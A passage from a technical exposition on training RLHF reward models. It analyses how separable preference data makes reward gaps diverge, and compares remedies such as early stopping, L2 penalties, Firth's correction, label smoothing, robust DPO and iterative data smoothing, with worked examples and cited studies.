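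### Steady accuracy, worsening calibration

Once the direction of θ has nearly settled, further training mostly multiplies all the gaps by a growing factor. This barely changes accuracy but pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1.

If 75 percent of annotators prefer the first response in a pair, and the one label in the training data agrees with them, the model predicts fresh labels for that pair correctly 75 percent of the time at every t above 0. Its expected loss on those labels starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.562 at t = 3.1, when the gap reaches log 3. It then climbs to 1.73 at t = 1,000 and 3.45 at t = 1,000,000.

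The same happens across a whole validation set. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin direction misorders any validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log t, because the loss on a mistake is roughly the size of the gap. They also trained a convolutional image classifier without regularization. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the norm of its last layer doubled.

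They conclude that one should decide when to stop training based on validation error, not validation loss. That is good advice for a classifier used only to pick a class. In RLHF, however, a rise in validation loss that comes purely from scale still changes the policy unless the developer raises β to compensate.

### Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam and rarely with plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so each parameter moves by about the same amount per step, however small its gradient. Soudry and colleagues noticed in a small simulation that Adam ended up in a different direction from gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) later identified that direction. Adam maximizes the smallest gap among parameter vectors whose largest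 entry is 1 in absolute value, whereas gradient descent maximizes it among vectors of Euclidean length 1.

The two limits can rank responses differently. Suppose the only training pair has a preferred response that is two units politer and one unit longer than the rejected one. Gradient descent gives politeness twice the weight of length, while Adam gives them equal weight. Now suppose a new response A is one unit less polite and 1.5 units longer than a new response B. The reward model trained with gradient descent scores B higher, and the one trained with Adam scores A higher, although both fit the training pair and its loss approaches 0 under both optimizers.

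Adam also diverges faster than gradient descent. In the one-pair problem, Adam with a constant step size increases the gap by about the same amount at every step, while gradient descent slows down as the slope shrinks. The small constant ε in Adam's denominator eventually slows this growth. PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁸ by default, and the slope falls to that value only when the gap reaches about 18.4. Gradient flow would need t = 100 million to reach that gap.

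Once the gradients are small compared with ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent and its direction starts to turn towards the Euclidean limit. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long each phase lasts. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the change comes after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for the default ε, ignoring constant factors. Getting a fixed distance closer to the Euclidean limit takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the step size shrinks like 1/t, that number grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε, and in practice a run would end long before getting that much closer.

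These results assume that every step uses the whole dataset, whereas reward models train on small batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that batch size can change the direction Adam tends to, though not the direction gradient descent tends to. For Adam with one example per step and no ε, the paper constructs datasets on which the limit is provably the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. On other datasets the limit depends on the data in a more complicated way. No current theorem gives the direction for a reward model trained with Adam on batches of, say, 64 pairs. Two developers with the same comparisons but different training settings can therefore end up with different rewards, even if both train for a very long time.

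### What a well-timed stop achieves

Early stopping means ending the run before the loss has converged. It always returns finite parameters, but the loss still has no minimizer. The parameters it returns depend on the starting point, the optimizer and when the run stops, as well as on the comparisons.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete analysis. It assumes Gaussian features, whose total variance is finite even if there are infinitely many of them, and labels drawn from a logistic model with a true parameter θ*. In preference terms, the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward is linear. It also assumes that the true reward gap has a finite standard deviation. The paper focuses on the case where this standard deviation is at most a constant, so annotators often disagree, and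 where there are at least as many feature directions as training examples, so the data are separable despite the disagreement. Gradient descent starts from zero with a constant step size η.

The simulation uses 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 samples. The variance of the i-th feature is 1/i², and the true parameter is 1 on the first 100 features and 0 on the rest. As gradient descent runs, both the expected logistic loss and the error rate on new data come close to their best possible values, then get worse as the model begins to fit every training label.

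The theory matches this picture. Excess risk is the expected loss on new data minus the lowest expected loss any parameter could achieve. For every problem that meets the assumptions, there is a stopping time at which the excess risk tends to 0 as the sample grows. The predicted probabilities then converge to the true ones, so the stopped model is calibrated as well as accurate. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any convex, smooth training loss L, any comparison vector u and any sufficiently small step:

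‖θₜ − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(θₜ) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

Suppose training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than L(u). One step earlier the loss was still above L(u), so the inequality implies that θ is within distance ‖u‖ of u. The stopped parameters therefore fit the training data at least as well as u does, and their norm is at most about twice ‖u‖. If u is the true parameter or a good approximation to it, standard results on small-norm vectors then imply that the stopped parameters also generalize well.

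If gradient descent never stops, the expected logistic loss tends to infinity. Wu and colleagues prove this for any sequence of parameter vectors θ whose length grows without bound while their direction converges. Because labels are noisy, every direction is wrong on a constant fraction of new examples, and the loss on those examples grows with the length of θ. The calibration error, which they define as the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, stays above a positive constant.

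Rescaling the final parameters would not repair all this, because their direction suffers too. Wu and colleagues consider problems with n samples, about n log n feature directions, and a true parameter that involves only a few of those directions. Any linear model that fits every training label then has an error rate that exceeds the best possible by at least a constant over √(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand samples to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially in the inverse of the excess error. If the i-th feature variance is 1/i² and the true parameter has finite length, their upper bounds imply an excess error of at most about n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms, so eight times as many samples are enough to halve the bound.

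Annotators also make plain mistakes, which the logistic model does not describe. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies data in which a fixed fraction of labels is flipped at random. If the feature variances fall quickly enough, gradient descent stopped at the right time achieves the best error rate any method could guarantee, up to a constant factor. With mildly more dimensions than samples, any linear model that fits all the labels has an excess error of at least a constant divided by log n, where n is the number of samples. So early stopping has an advantage even when the labels do not follow the logistic model.

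All of these guarantees use a stopping time that nobody could compute. Wu and colleagues analyze two rules. One stops when the training loss falls to the value the true parameter would have on the same data, and the other uses a truncated version of the true parameter. Buna and colleagues stop when the parameter vector is four times as long as the best one. Each rule requires knowing the reward that training is supposed to learn, so the theorems prove that a good stopping point exists but don't show how to find it. Buna and colleagues note that rules based on the data alone are best understood for regression, and that noisy classification with the logistic loss raises further difficulties.

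The one-pair problem shows why the best stopping time depends on the true reward. If the true reward gap is g*, the flow reaches it at t = g* + exp(g*) − 1. This time is 0.9 for a pair on which 60 percent of annotators agree, 3.1 for 75 percent and 103 for 99 percent. These times assume that the label matches the majority. Averaging over both possible labels lowers the best time for the 75 percent pair from 3.1 to 1.2. A dataset contains pairs with many levels of agreement, but early stopping uses the same stopping time for all of them.

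A developer may be able to get partly around the problem by estimating the expected loss of the true parameter. This loss equals the average entropy of the annotators' choices, which the developer could estimate by collecting several labels for each pair in a sample. If annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair, for instance, the developer would stop training when the training loss reached about 0.56. Wu and colleagues prove nothing about a rule based on such an estimate.

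### Stopping and L2 regularization

L2 regularization adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which makes the minimizer finite and unique. Developers often treat early stopping as a cheap substitute for it. Wu and colleagues show how far that is true. Match a run of t steps of size η with the penalty λ = 1/(ηt), and let u be the regularized minimizer. For any convex, smooth loss and any t,

‖θₜ − u‖ ≤ ‖θₜ‖/√2.

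The norm of the stopped parameters is therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the regularized ones, and the angle between the two vectors is at most 45 degrees. In the one-pair problem, they are closer than these bounds guarantee. At t = 1,000 the stopped gap is 6.90 and the regularized gap is 5.25, and at t = 1,000,000 they are 13.82 and 11.38.

An angle of 45 degrees is still large, since two rewards that far apart would disagree on a quarter of all pairs if feature differences were spread evenly in all directions. On separable data the angle shrinks to 0 in the long run, because both paths tend to the maximum-margin direction. Wu and colleagues also show that the distance between the paths vanishes if the pairs with the smallest margin span the same space as the whole dataset and λ can be chosen freely for each t. If those pairs don't span the same space, the distance can grow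 without limit, as they show in an example with only two data points. Early stopping therefore resembles L2 regularization and makes approximately the same assumption about the reward, namely a prior centred on zero.

### One epoch, and how to choose the stopping point

The usual stopping rule for reward models, training for one epoch, is much cruder. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, is an influential source for this rule. It describes a six-billion-parameter reward model trained for one epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference, but with more epochs the model quickly overfit the data, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss".

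A good argument for training for only one epoch is that, as long as every pair is new to the model, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, and the model cannot lower the loss by memorizing labels it has already seen. From the second epoch on, training descends the loss on this particular sample, and the sample may be separable even if the underlying preferences are not. But when the true preferences are deterministic, as in best-of-N data from a consistent judge, the expected loss has no finite minimizer either, so one epoch is as arbitrary a stopping point as any other.

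Later evidence on the one-epoch rule is mixed, partly because different teams measure different things. InstructGPT's developers looked at validation loss, which can rise just because the rewards grow in scale. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, describes reward models trained until validation accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. Even after five epochs, accuracy had not fallen significantly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that training for more than one epoch can help. Eight of the team's eighteen best models had trained for two. But Cohere's models collapsed on a second pass, so the safe number of epochs evidently varies with the model and the data.

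The *RewardBench 2* result concerns ranking only. Five of the benchmark's six parts test whether the model gives the one correct response a higher reward than three wrong ones. The sixth uses questions with several correct answers and tests whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change any of these scores, so the benchmark cannot be used to tell whether a second epoch inflated the scale.

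Validation accuracy doesn't respond to scale either, and it is also a coarse measure. One of the validation sets in *A Long Way to Go* has 1,600 examples. At 70 percent accuracy, the standard error on that many pairs is about 1.1 percentage points, which is probably larger than the difference between neighbouring checkpoints. Validation loss is finer and does respond to scale, but it mixes scale with ranking quality.

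*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected loss into calibration error, which an ideal adjustment of the predicted probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. In the paper's experiments, the two errors reach their minima at different times during training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimizes neither. The paper proposes stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting calibration afterwards. It estimates refinement error as the validation loss that remains after temperature scaling, which multiplies the model's log-probabilities by the constant that gives the lowest validation loss. Across several architectures and types of data, this method gave a lower test loss than stopping on validation loss directly.

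For a reward model, the same procedure would multiply every gap g by a constant c and choose the c that minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−cg)) over held-out pairs. This is a logistic regression with one parameter, so a finite best c exists if the model orders at least one held-out pair correctly and at least one wrongly, which is nearly certain with ordinary human data. The held-out labels then determine the scale that the training labels did not. Multiplying by c does not change the size of one gap relative to another, so a gap that is too large because its pair had a single label stays too large relative to the others.

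A good validation score also does not guarantee that a reward is safe to optimize. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), small reward models trained for five epochs had slightly different validation losses, but these differences did not predict which models suffered overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, but optimization moves the policy towards responses that may be rare in both.

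### What early stopping assumes

Early stopping favours parameters near the starting point, so it works well if some parameter vector close to the start approximates the true reward. In the proof by Wu and colleagues, the length of the comparison vector u measures this distance from the start. For a linear reward that starts at zero, stopping early amounts to assuming that true reward gaps are moderate unless the data strongly indicate otherwise. Fine-tuning a language model starts from its pretrained weights, so the assumption is that some weights near those give a good reward. The theorems do not cover fine-tuning.

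Early stopping also relies on the model learning the directions that matter first. Near the start, gradient descent fits each direction at a speed proportional to the variance of the features along it. In the simulation described above, the first feature has 10,000 times the variance of the hundredth, so the model learns it correspondingly faster. The true parameter lies entirely within the first 100 of 2,000 directions, which suits early stopping very well.

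If the true reward depends on directions of low variance, early stopping still works in the limit, but the guarantee becomes very weak. Wu and colleagues give bounds for the case where the i-th direction has variance i^(−a) and contributes i^(−b) to the variance of the true gap. When a = 2 and b is above 3, their general bound on the excess risk halves with about four times as much data, ignoring logarithms. When a = 2 and b = 1.1, the reward is spread across many low-variance directions, and halving the bound takes about two million times as much data. A rare but serious flaw in a response, such as one wrong dose in a long and otherwise helpful medical answer, could well correspond to such a direction.

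The three-arm example of Zhu and colleagues shows how early stopping can help or hurt. Arm 1 has beaten arm 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and arm 3 has beaten arm 1 in their only comparison. If all three rewards start at 0 and follow the gradient flow of the total loss, then by t = 0.01 the gap between arms 1 and 2 is within 0.02 of its final value of 1, and arm 1 has the highest reward. The single label lifts arm 3 above arm 1 only at about t = 0.6. Stopping between those times picks arm 1, which is correct in their example because the label was a fluke. The same training data could also arise if arm 3 were the best response, and then stopping at that point would pick the wrong arm.

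## Penalties, priors and label-noise models for rewards

Early stopping limits a reward gap by limiting the length of the run. A developer can also change the loss so that the result no longer depends on when training ends. Each change amounts to an assumption about the true reward or about the annotators, and solving for a single pair shows which one. Suppose the first response has won all m of its comparisons with the second. The ordinary loss on this pair, m log(1 + exp(−g)), has no finite minimizer in the reward gap g for any m. The gaps that minimize the loss under five common remedies are as follows.

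| Remedy | 1 win | 10 wins | 1,000 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.63 | 3.36 | 7.23 |
| Firth's correction | 1.10 | 3.04 | 7.60 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10% chance of a random answer | none | none | none |
| Noise correction from robust DPO | none | none | none |

### L2 penalties and Gaussian priors

An L2 penalty on the gap adds (λ/2)g² to the loss. Setting the slope to zero gives

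λg = m/(1 + exp(g)).

The left side rises from 0 and the right side falls, so they are equal at exactly one gap. For one win, that gap is 1.63 at λ = 0.1 and 3.36 at λ = 0.01. Ten wins at λ = 0.1 also give 3.36, because multiplying the number of labels by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten. The penalty therefore has less effect as labels accumulate. The fitted gap converges to the true one if annotators sometimes disagree, but grows roughly like log m if they never do.

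As Fang and colleagues explain, penalizing the likelihood is equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a prior. For an L2 penalty, the prior on the gap is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√λ, which is 3.16 at λ = 0.1 and 10 at λ = 0.01. Averaged over this prior, two independent annotators would agree on a pair about 78 percent of the time at λ = 0.1 and 92 percent at λ = 0.01. Choosing a small λ therefore means assuming that annotators are nearly unanimous on most questions, although it may look cautious.

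One label per pair is not enough to estimate λ if every pair has its own gap. A symmetric prior of any width gives each response an even chance of winning, so single labels are equally probable under every λ. Second labels on a sample of pairs make it possible to estimate λ. For example, if two annotators agree on 70 percent of pairs, a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of about 2 reproduces that rate. This standard deviation corresponds to λ = 0.25, which gives a gap of 1.04 after one win.

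Training code usually averages the loss over pairs instead of summing it, which changes the meaning of λ. A penalty of λ on the average of n losses equals a penalty of nλ on their sum, so if λ stays fixed while the dataset grows, the prior becomes narrower. A pair's gap then depends on its share of the labels. At λ = 0.1, a pair with one of 1,000 labels, whose gap is a separate parameter, gets a gap of 0.005.

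In practice, developers penalize a model's parameters rather than its reward gaps. For a linear reward, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² implies that the gap for a pair with feature difference z has a prior standard deviation of ‖z‖/√λ. Under this prior, responses that differ more in their features tend to differ more in reward, even if those features have nothing to do with quality.

A penalty on only some of a network's parameters may not produce a finite minimizer. Suppose the gap is w × h, where h comes from the earlier layers, and the penalty covers only the output weight w. Setting w = 1/k and h = k² makes the gap k and the penalty λ/(2k²), so as k grows, both the loss and the penalty tend to 0. In reward models, the gap seems to grow mainly through h. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four models with one to three billion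 parameters. The norm of the output weights stayed close to its initial value of 1, while the distance between the two responses' hidden states, the inputs to the output layer, kept growing.

### Firth's correction

Statisticians have a standard remedy for separation that needs no λ. David Firth's correction penalizes the likelihood with the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. For one pair, the information is proportional to σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), so the penalized log-likelihood after m wins is

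(m + ½) log σ(g) + ½ log(1 − σ(g)).

This is the log-likelihood of m + ½ wins and half a loss. It is maximized at a gap of log(2m + 1), which is log 3 ≈ 1.10 after one win and log 21 ≈ 3.04 after ten. The half-loss doesn't grow as wins accumulate, so its influence fades.

The Jeffreys prior on the gap has a standard deviation of π, almost the same as the Gaussian prior at λ = 0.1, and implies that two annotators agree 75 percent of the time. Its tails fall off exponentially, more slowly than the Gaussian's, so it gives a smaller gap than the Gaussian after one win but a larger one after a thousand.

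Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that the penalty gives finite estimates in a broad class of models for binary outcomes, including logistic regression, and pulls the fitted probabilities towards equality. They compute the estimates by repeating ordinary maximum-likelihood fits with adjusted counts. For logistic regression, this adds a fraction of a win and an equal fraction of a loss to each pair. The added labels total d, the number of parameters, so the correction is slight when there are many more pairs than parameters.

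Firth's correction breaks down when there are fewer comparison pairs than reward parameters. The information matrix is then singular and its determinant is zero for every parameter vector θ, so the penalty does not favor any reward over another. The correction could work for a linear reward on a few thousand frozen features, given enough pairs, but not for all the weights of a fine-tuned language model.

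### A beta prior in a reward model

The Jeffreys and uniform priors on a preference probability are both beta distributions, but they add different numbers of imaginary labels. On the scale of the gap, the uniform prior adds one win and one loss, so the best gap after m wins and no losses is log(m + 1).

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built this prior into a neural reward model. Their model reads N example comparisons in its prompt and then judges a new pair. For each response it outputs a utility and a confidence score, which together define a beta distribution for z, the probability that the first response wins. The difference in utilities, u, sets the distribution's mean to σ(u), and the confidence scores determine how narrow it is. When the first response wins, the loss is

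average of −log z + λₙ KL(model's distribution ‖ uniform distribution), with λₙ = λ/N.

Their Theorem 3.2 proves that this loss has a unique finite minimizer. This holds because, up to a constant, the loss equals λₙ times the KL divergence from the model's distribution to a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 1/λₙ and 1, so it is lowest when the two distributions are equal. The optimal utility gap is log(1 + 1/λₙ), as if the first response had won 1/λₙ comparisons under a uniform prior.

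At λ = 0.1, one example in the prompt thus counts as ten wins and gives a gap of 2.40, while sixteen examples count as 160 wins and give a gap of 5.08. The paper says that examples from other prompts are not repeated observations of the same pair, so the number of wins assigned to each example is a design choice. Labelling the pair again doesn't change the gap, because each copy of the label adds its own penalty. The theorem also assumes that the model can freely choose its outputs for each pair, which a network with shared weights may be unable to do.

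An ablation supports the penalty. The researchers flipped a varying share of the examples in the prompt and measured how closely the model's choices followed that share. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the KL term, 0.14 with a fixed weight of 0.1 and 0.10 with the weight λ/N. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts had an error of 0.26. With four examples, the fixed weight did better, with an error of 0.20 against 0.24 for λ/N. These errors measure how well the model responds to its prompt, not how well it matches the frequencies with which people disagree.

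### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats each recorded choice as slightly uncertain. The chosen response counts as the winner with weight 1 − ε and as the loser with weight ε, so the loss on one label is

(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−g)) + ε log(1 + exp(g)).

When one item in a pair always wins, the loss is minimized where σ(g) = 1 − ε, so the reward gap is g = log((1 − ε)/ε). This is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01. The number of wins doesn't change this gap, because each label puts the same weight ε on the opposite preference. Because of that weight, a large gap in either direction increases the loss. A linear reward therefore has a finite minimizer on any dataset whose feature differences span the parameter space.

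The symbol ε has two meanings in the literature. *RRPO* (2025), which smooths the labels of a reward model for emotional speech, spreads ε evenly over all classes, including the correct one. With two classes, the correct label has a weight of 1 − ε/2 and the largest gap is log((2 − ε)/ε), or 2.94 at ε = 0.1. Copying a value of ε between codebases can therefore change the largest gap without the user noticing.

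Smoothing also distorts the fit on pairs where annotators disagree. If a share p of them prefers the first response, the smoothed loss fits ε + (1 − 2ε)p instead of p. At ε = 0.1, a true preference of 75 percent becomes 70 percent and the reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85, no matter how many labels the developer collects. Strong preferences become almost indistinguishable, since the reward gaps for 99 and 99.9 percent should differ by 2.31 but differ by only 0.08. Label smoothing is a reasonable choice if no real preference is stronger than 1 − ε and the bias towards even odds does little harm.

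The ceiling applies only to pairs that occur in training. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and annotators never compare A with C, smoothing at ε = 0.1 gives each compared pair a gap of 2.20, which puts A ahead of C by 4.39.

Smoothing can also improve the ranking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it as a baseline for two small Gemma models. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, smoothing raised average accuracy from 61.1 to 65.8 percent for one model and from 67.5 to 74.7 percent for the other. The gains came from the safety and reasoning sections, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell by one or two points. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the smoothed gaps are the right size.

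### Random answers and flipped labels

A model of annotator error sounds like the same idea as label smoothing but has nearly the opposite effect. Paul Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents for video games and simulated robots on human comparisons in 2017, assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of the random answers favour each response, so the predicted probability of a win is

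0.05 + 0.9 σ(g).

This probability rises towards 0.95 as the gap grows but stays below it. For a pair in which the same item always wins, the loss therefore keeps falling towards −log 0.95, about 0.051, without reaching it. Under gradient flow from g = 0, the gap diverges almost as fast as with the ordinary loss, reaching 6.85 at t = 1,000 instead of 6.90.

The noise model can even remove a finite minimizer that the ordinary loss has. Suppose 97 of 100 annotators prefer the first response. The ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of log(97/3), or 3.48, because the loss on the three dissenting labels keeps rising as the gap grows. Under the noise model, the loss on a dissenting label never exceeds −log 0.05, about 3.0, because the label may have been a random answer. Noise can account for all the dissent, so the best gap is infinite. The same happens whenever at least 95 percent of the labels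 agree.

Answering at random 10 percent of the time is equivalent to flipping 5 percent of labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from this flip model, with a flip rate ε, and show that the label-smoothing loss is an upper bound on its loss. Replacing a loss with an upper bound can change the minimizer a great deal, as it does here. They object to both losses because neither equals, on average, the loss that clean labels would have given. Their correction does:

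[(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−g)) − ε log(1 + exp(g))] / (1 − 2ε).

In their method, robust DPO, g is the gap in implicit reward, but the same formula works for a reward model. Since log(1 + exp(g)) equals log(1 + exp(−g)) + g, the corrected loss simplifies to

log(1 + exp(−g)) − cg, with c = ε/(1 − 2ε).

The slope is below −c at every gap, so when one response in a pair always wins, the loss falls without limit as the gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues report c as a minimum weight on each pair's gradient, and point out that robust DPO therefore makes larger updates than ordinary DPO. With ε = 0.05, gradient flow reaches a gap of about 58 at t = 1,000, more than eight times the gap under the ordinary loss.

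The table shows the best gap for different levels of agreement, with ε = 0.05 for all three treatments of noise.

| Share preferring the first response | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Random-answer model | Robust DPO's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 97% | 3.48 | 2.48 | none | none |
| 100% | none | 2.94 | none | none |

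Label smoothing makes every gap smaller. The random-answer model and the correction make every gap larger, because they treat some of the dissenting labels as errors and so estimate a stronger preference than the labels suggest. Both give the same best gap when one exists. When none exists, the random-answer loss levels off, while the corrected loss goes to minus infinity.

The correction is right on average over many labels, if the share of flips is as assumed. Language-model data usually has only one label per pair, which leaves no flips to average over within a pair. Robust DPO still did better in the experiments. In one, the researchers trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, after flipping labels at random with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the average true reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for DPO with label smoothing.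 Each step used 16 pairs, so the run made only 1.6 passes over the data and the gaps had little time to diverge.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, with no flips added and ε set to 0.1, robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B over its starting model by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO and 39 percent for DPO with smoothing. But when the film-review experiment trained a separate reward model, smoothing raised the policy's average reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the correction raised it to 0.94.

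Robust DPO remains in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss and says that an ε between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real annotation noise. At those values c = ε/(1 − 2ε) is between 0.056 and 0.33, so developers who use the loss still need a penalty, a bound or a short training run to keep the gaps finite.

### Bounded heads and norm constraints

Squashing each reward into the interval from −1 to 1 with a hyperbolic tangent protects the policy from infinite reward gaps, but the parameters still diverge. Suppose the same response always wins a comparison, and the winner and loser have rewards tanh(u) and −tanh(u). Under gradient flow, u grows roughly like ½ log t, and the gradient shrinks toward zero as the tanh curve flattens.

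Such a bound assumes that at most σ(2), or 88 percent, of annotators would prefer one response to another. It also makes reward gaps depend on how many responses share the range. Suppose four responses form a chain in which each always beats the next, and nobody compares the other pairs. The loss is then lowest when each neighbouring pair has a gap of 2/3, which corresponds to a preference of 66 percent. With only two responses, unanimous labels give a gap of 2, or 88 percent.

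A soft bound penalizes only rewards beyond some limit. *SR-Reward* (2025), a method for learning rewards from demonstrations, adds the square of any excess over 1 to its loss. Its rewards are vector lengths, which can't be negative, so an upper limit is enough. Rewards learned from comparisons would need a lower limit too, because otherwise training could keep widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards by pushing the rejected one towards minus infinity.

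Under a norm constraint, ‖θ‖ ≤ B, the minimizer is finite, but if the data are separable its norm is always exactly B, so the developer's choice of B determines the reward's scale. This remains true however many labels are collected, as long as the data stay separable, whereas an L2 penalty loses influence as labels accumulate. The constraint is justified if the developer knows the scale of the true reward from some other source.

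Theoretical guarantees often depend on such a bound. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the parameters and the function that generates the policy's log-probabilities are bounded, so even their corrected loss has a minimum. Their error bound grows exponentially with α, the limit on that function. Raising α from 1/β to 2.5/β, where β is the KL coefficient, multiplies the main term by about 390.

Zhu and colleagues found the same dependence in pessimistic maximum likelihood, which subtracts an uncertainty margin from each fitted reward. Its guarantee requires bounded rewards. In their simulations with unbounded rewards, it failed much like the unpenalized estimate, as expected, since subtracting a finite margin from an infinite reward leaves it infinite.

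Another approach is to normalize the rewards inside the loss. Hong, Lee and colleagues test a baseline that divides each gap by √(r₁² + r₂²), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. The ratio can't exceed √2, and it reaches that value whenever r₁ is positive and r₂ = −r₁. Rewards of ±0.001 and ±1,000 therefore minimize the loss equally well. The loss has finite minimizers, but the comparisons don't determine their scale.

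The paper's own proposal, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, is meant to restrain extreme rewards. It adds λ times the square of the mean reward in each batch, taken over chosen and rejected responses together. As written, this penalty does not limit the gap between the two rewards in a pair, because rewards of a and −a have a mean of zero for every a. If one response always wins, the gap can grow without bound while the penalty stays at zero. The gradient printed in the paper is proportional to each response's own reward, which would be correct for a different penalty, one on the mean of the squared rewards. That penalty would give a finite gap.

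The method still performed well. The team trained reward models on 51,200 pairs and tested them on new prompts, responses from unfamiliar models, and both together. The regularized models agreed better with the model that had supplied the labels. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy on difficult comparisons rose by more than 5 percent. A policy trained on the resulting reward wrote 40 percent shorter responses and had a 7 percent higher win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. If the experiments used the penalty as written, these gains came from controlling the general level of the rewards, not from bounding the gaps.

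*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tests a similar penalty. It squares the sum of the chosen and rejected rewards in each pair, which is again zero when they are a and −a. The developers tried weights up to 0.1 and chose no regularization as the default. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) finds that, with graded labels, a penalty on the learned thresholds also keeps the rewards bounded.

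### Iterative data smoothing

Label smoothing fixes the doubt about each label in advance. Iterative data smoothing, the method of Zhu and colleagues, lets the doubt depend on what the model has learned. Each comparison has a soft label y, which starts at the recorded value of 0 or 1. Every round of training then takes two steps:

1. Update the reward by gradient descent on the logistic loss, using the current soft labels, with step size η.
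2. Replace each y with (1 − κ)y + κσ(g), where σ(g) is the updated model's prediction for that comparison and κ is a rate between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.7, the value in their language-model experiments, a label of 1 on a pair that the model predicts with probability 0.70 becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.79. The next round trains on 0.79 instead of 1, so the loss does much less to widen the reward gap.

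On a pair always won, this process has an exact solution in the limit of small steps. The gap grows at speed s(y − σ(g)), where s is proportional to η and to the pair's share of the labels, and the label falls at speed κ(y − σ(g)). The two speeds have a fixed ratio, so g/s + y/κ never changes. It starts at 1/κ, because g = 0 and y = 1. The process ends when y = σ(g), and substituting this gives

(κ/s)g = 1/(1 + exp(g)).

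This is the equation for an L2 penalty with λ = κ/s. If κ/s is 0.1, the gap ends at 1.63. With ten times the share of labels for the pair, it ends at 3.36. The same reasoning applies to any linear reward trained from zero with small steps on the whole dataset. With one soft label per comparison, training ends at the minimizer of the average loss plus (κ/2η)‖θ‖², so iterative data smoothing is equivalent to a Gaussian prior in this setting.

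The paper's theory describes a slightly different process, with a single y for each pair, representing trust in the recorded labels, instead of a soft label for each comparison. If each response in a pair was preferred at least once, the pair's reward gap eventually returns to 0, so training has to end before the labels have moved far. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the labels change little during training and the reward has ample time to fit them, the fitted probability comes close to the observed frequency μ. Their bound contains the factor μ(1 − μ), which is 0 for a unanimous pair, so it guarantees nothing in the case where the ordinary loss has no finite minimizer.

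In their three-arm example, arm 1 is better than arm 3 but can lose the only comparison between them. When it does, label smoothing at ε = 0.1 puts arm 3 ahead of arm 1 by 2.20, and Firth's correction puts it ahead by 1.10. Both gaps are finite but favour the wrong arm. At β = 0.1, even the smaller gap gives policy odds of 59,000 to 1 in favour of arm 3 if the reference policy gives the two arms equal probability.

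Iterative data smoothing with κ/η = 0.1, the ratio used in the paper's bandit simulations, gives rewards of about 0.40, −0.40 and 0.006 if every step uses the whole dataset. Arm 1 ranks first because the penalty acts on the average loss, where one label in 1,001 has very little weight. But the method assumes that rarely compared responses are about average. If arm 3 were actually the best, it would have to beat arm 1 more than 50 times in a row to overtake it.

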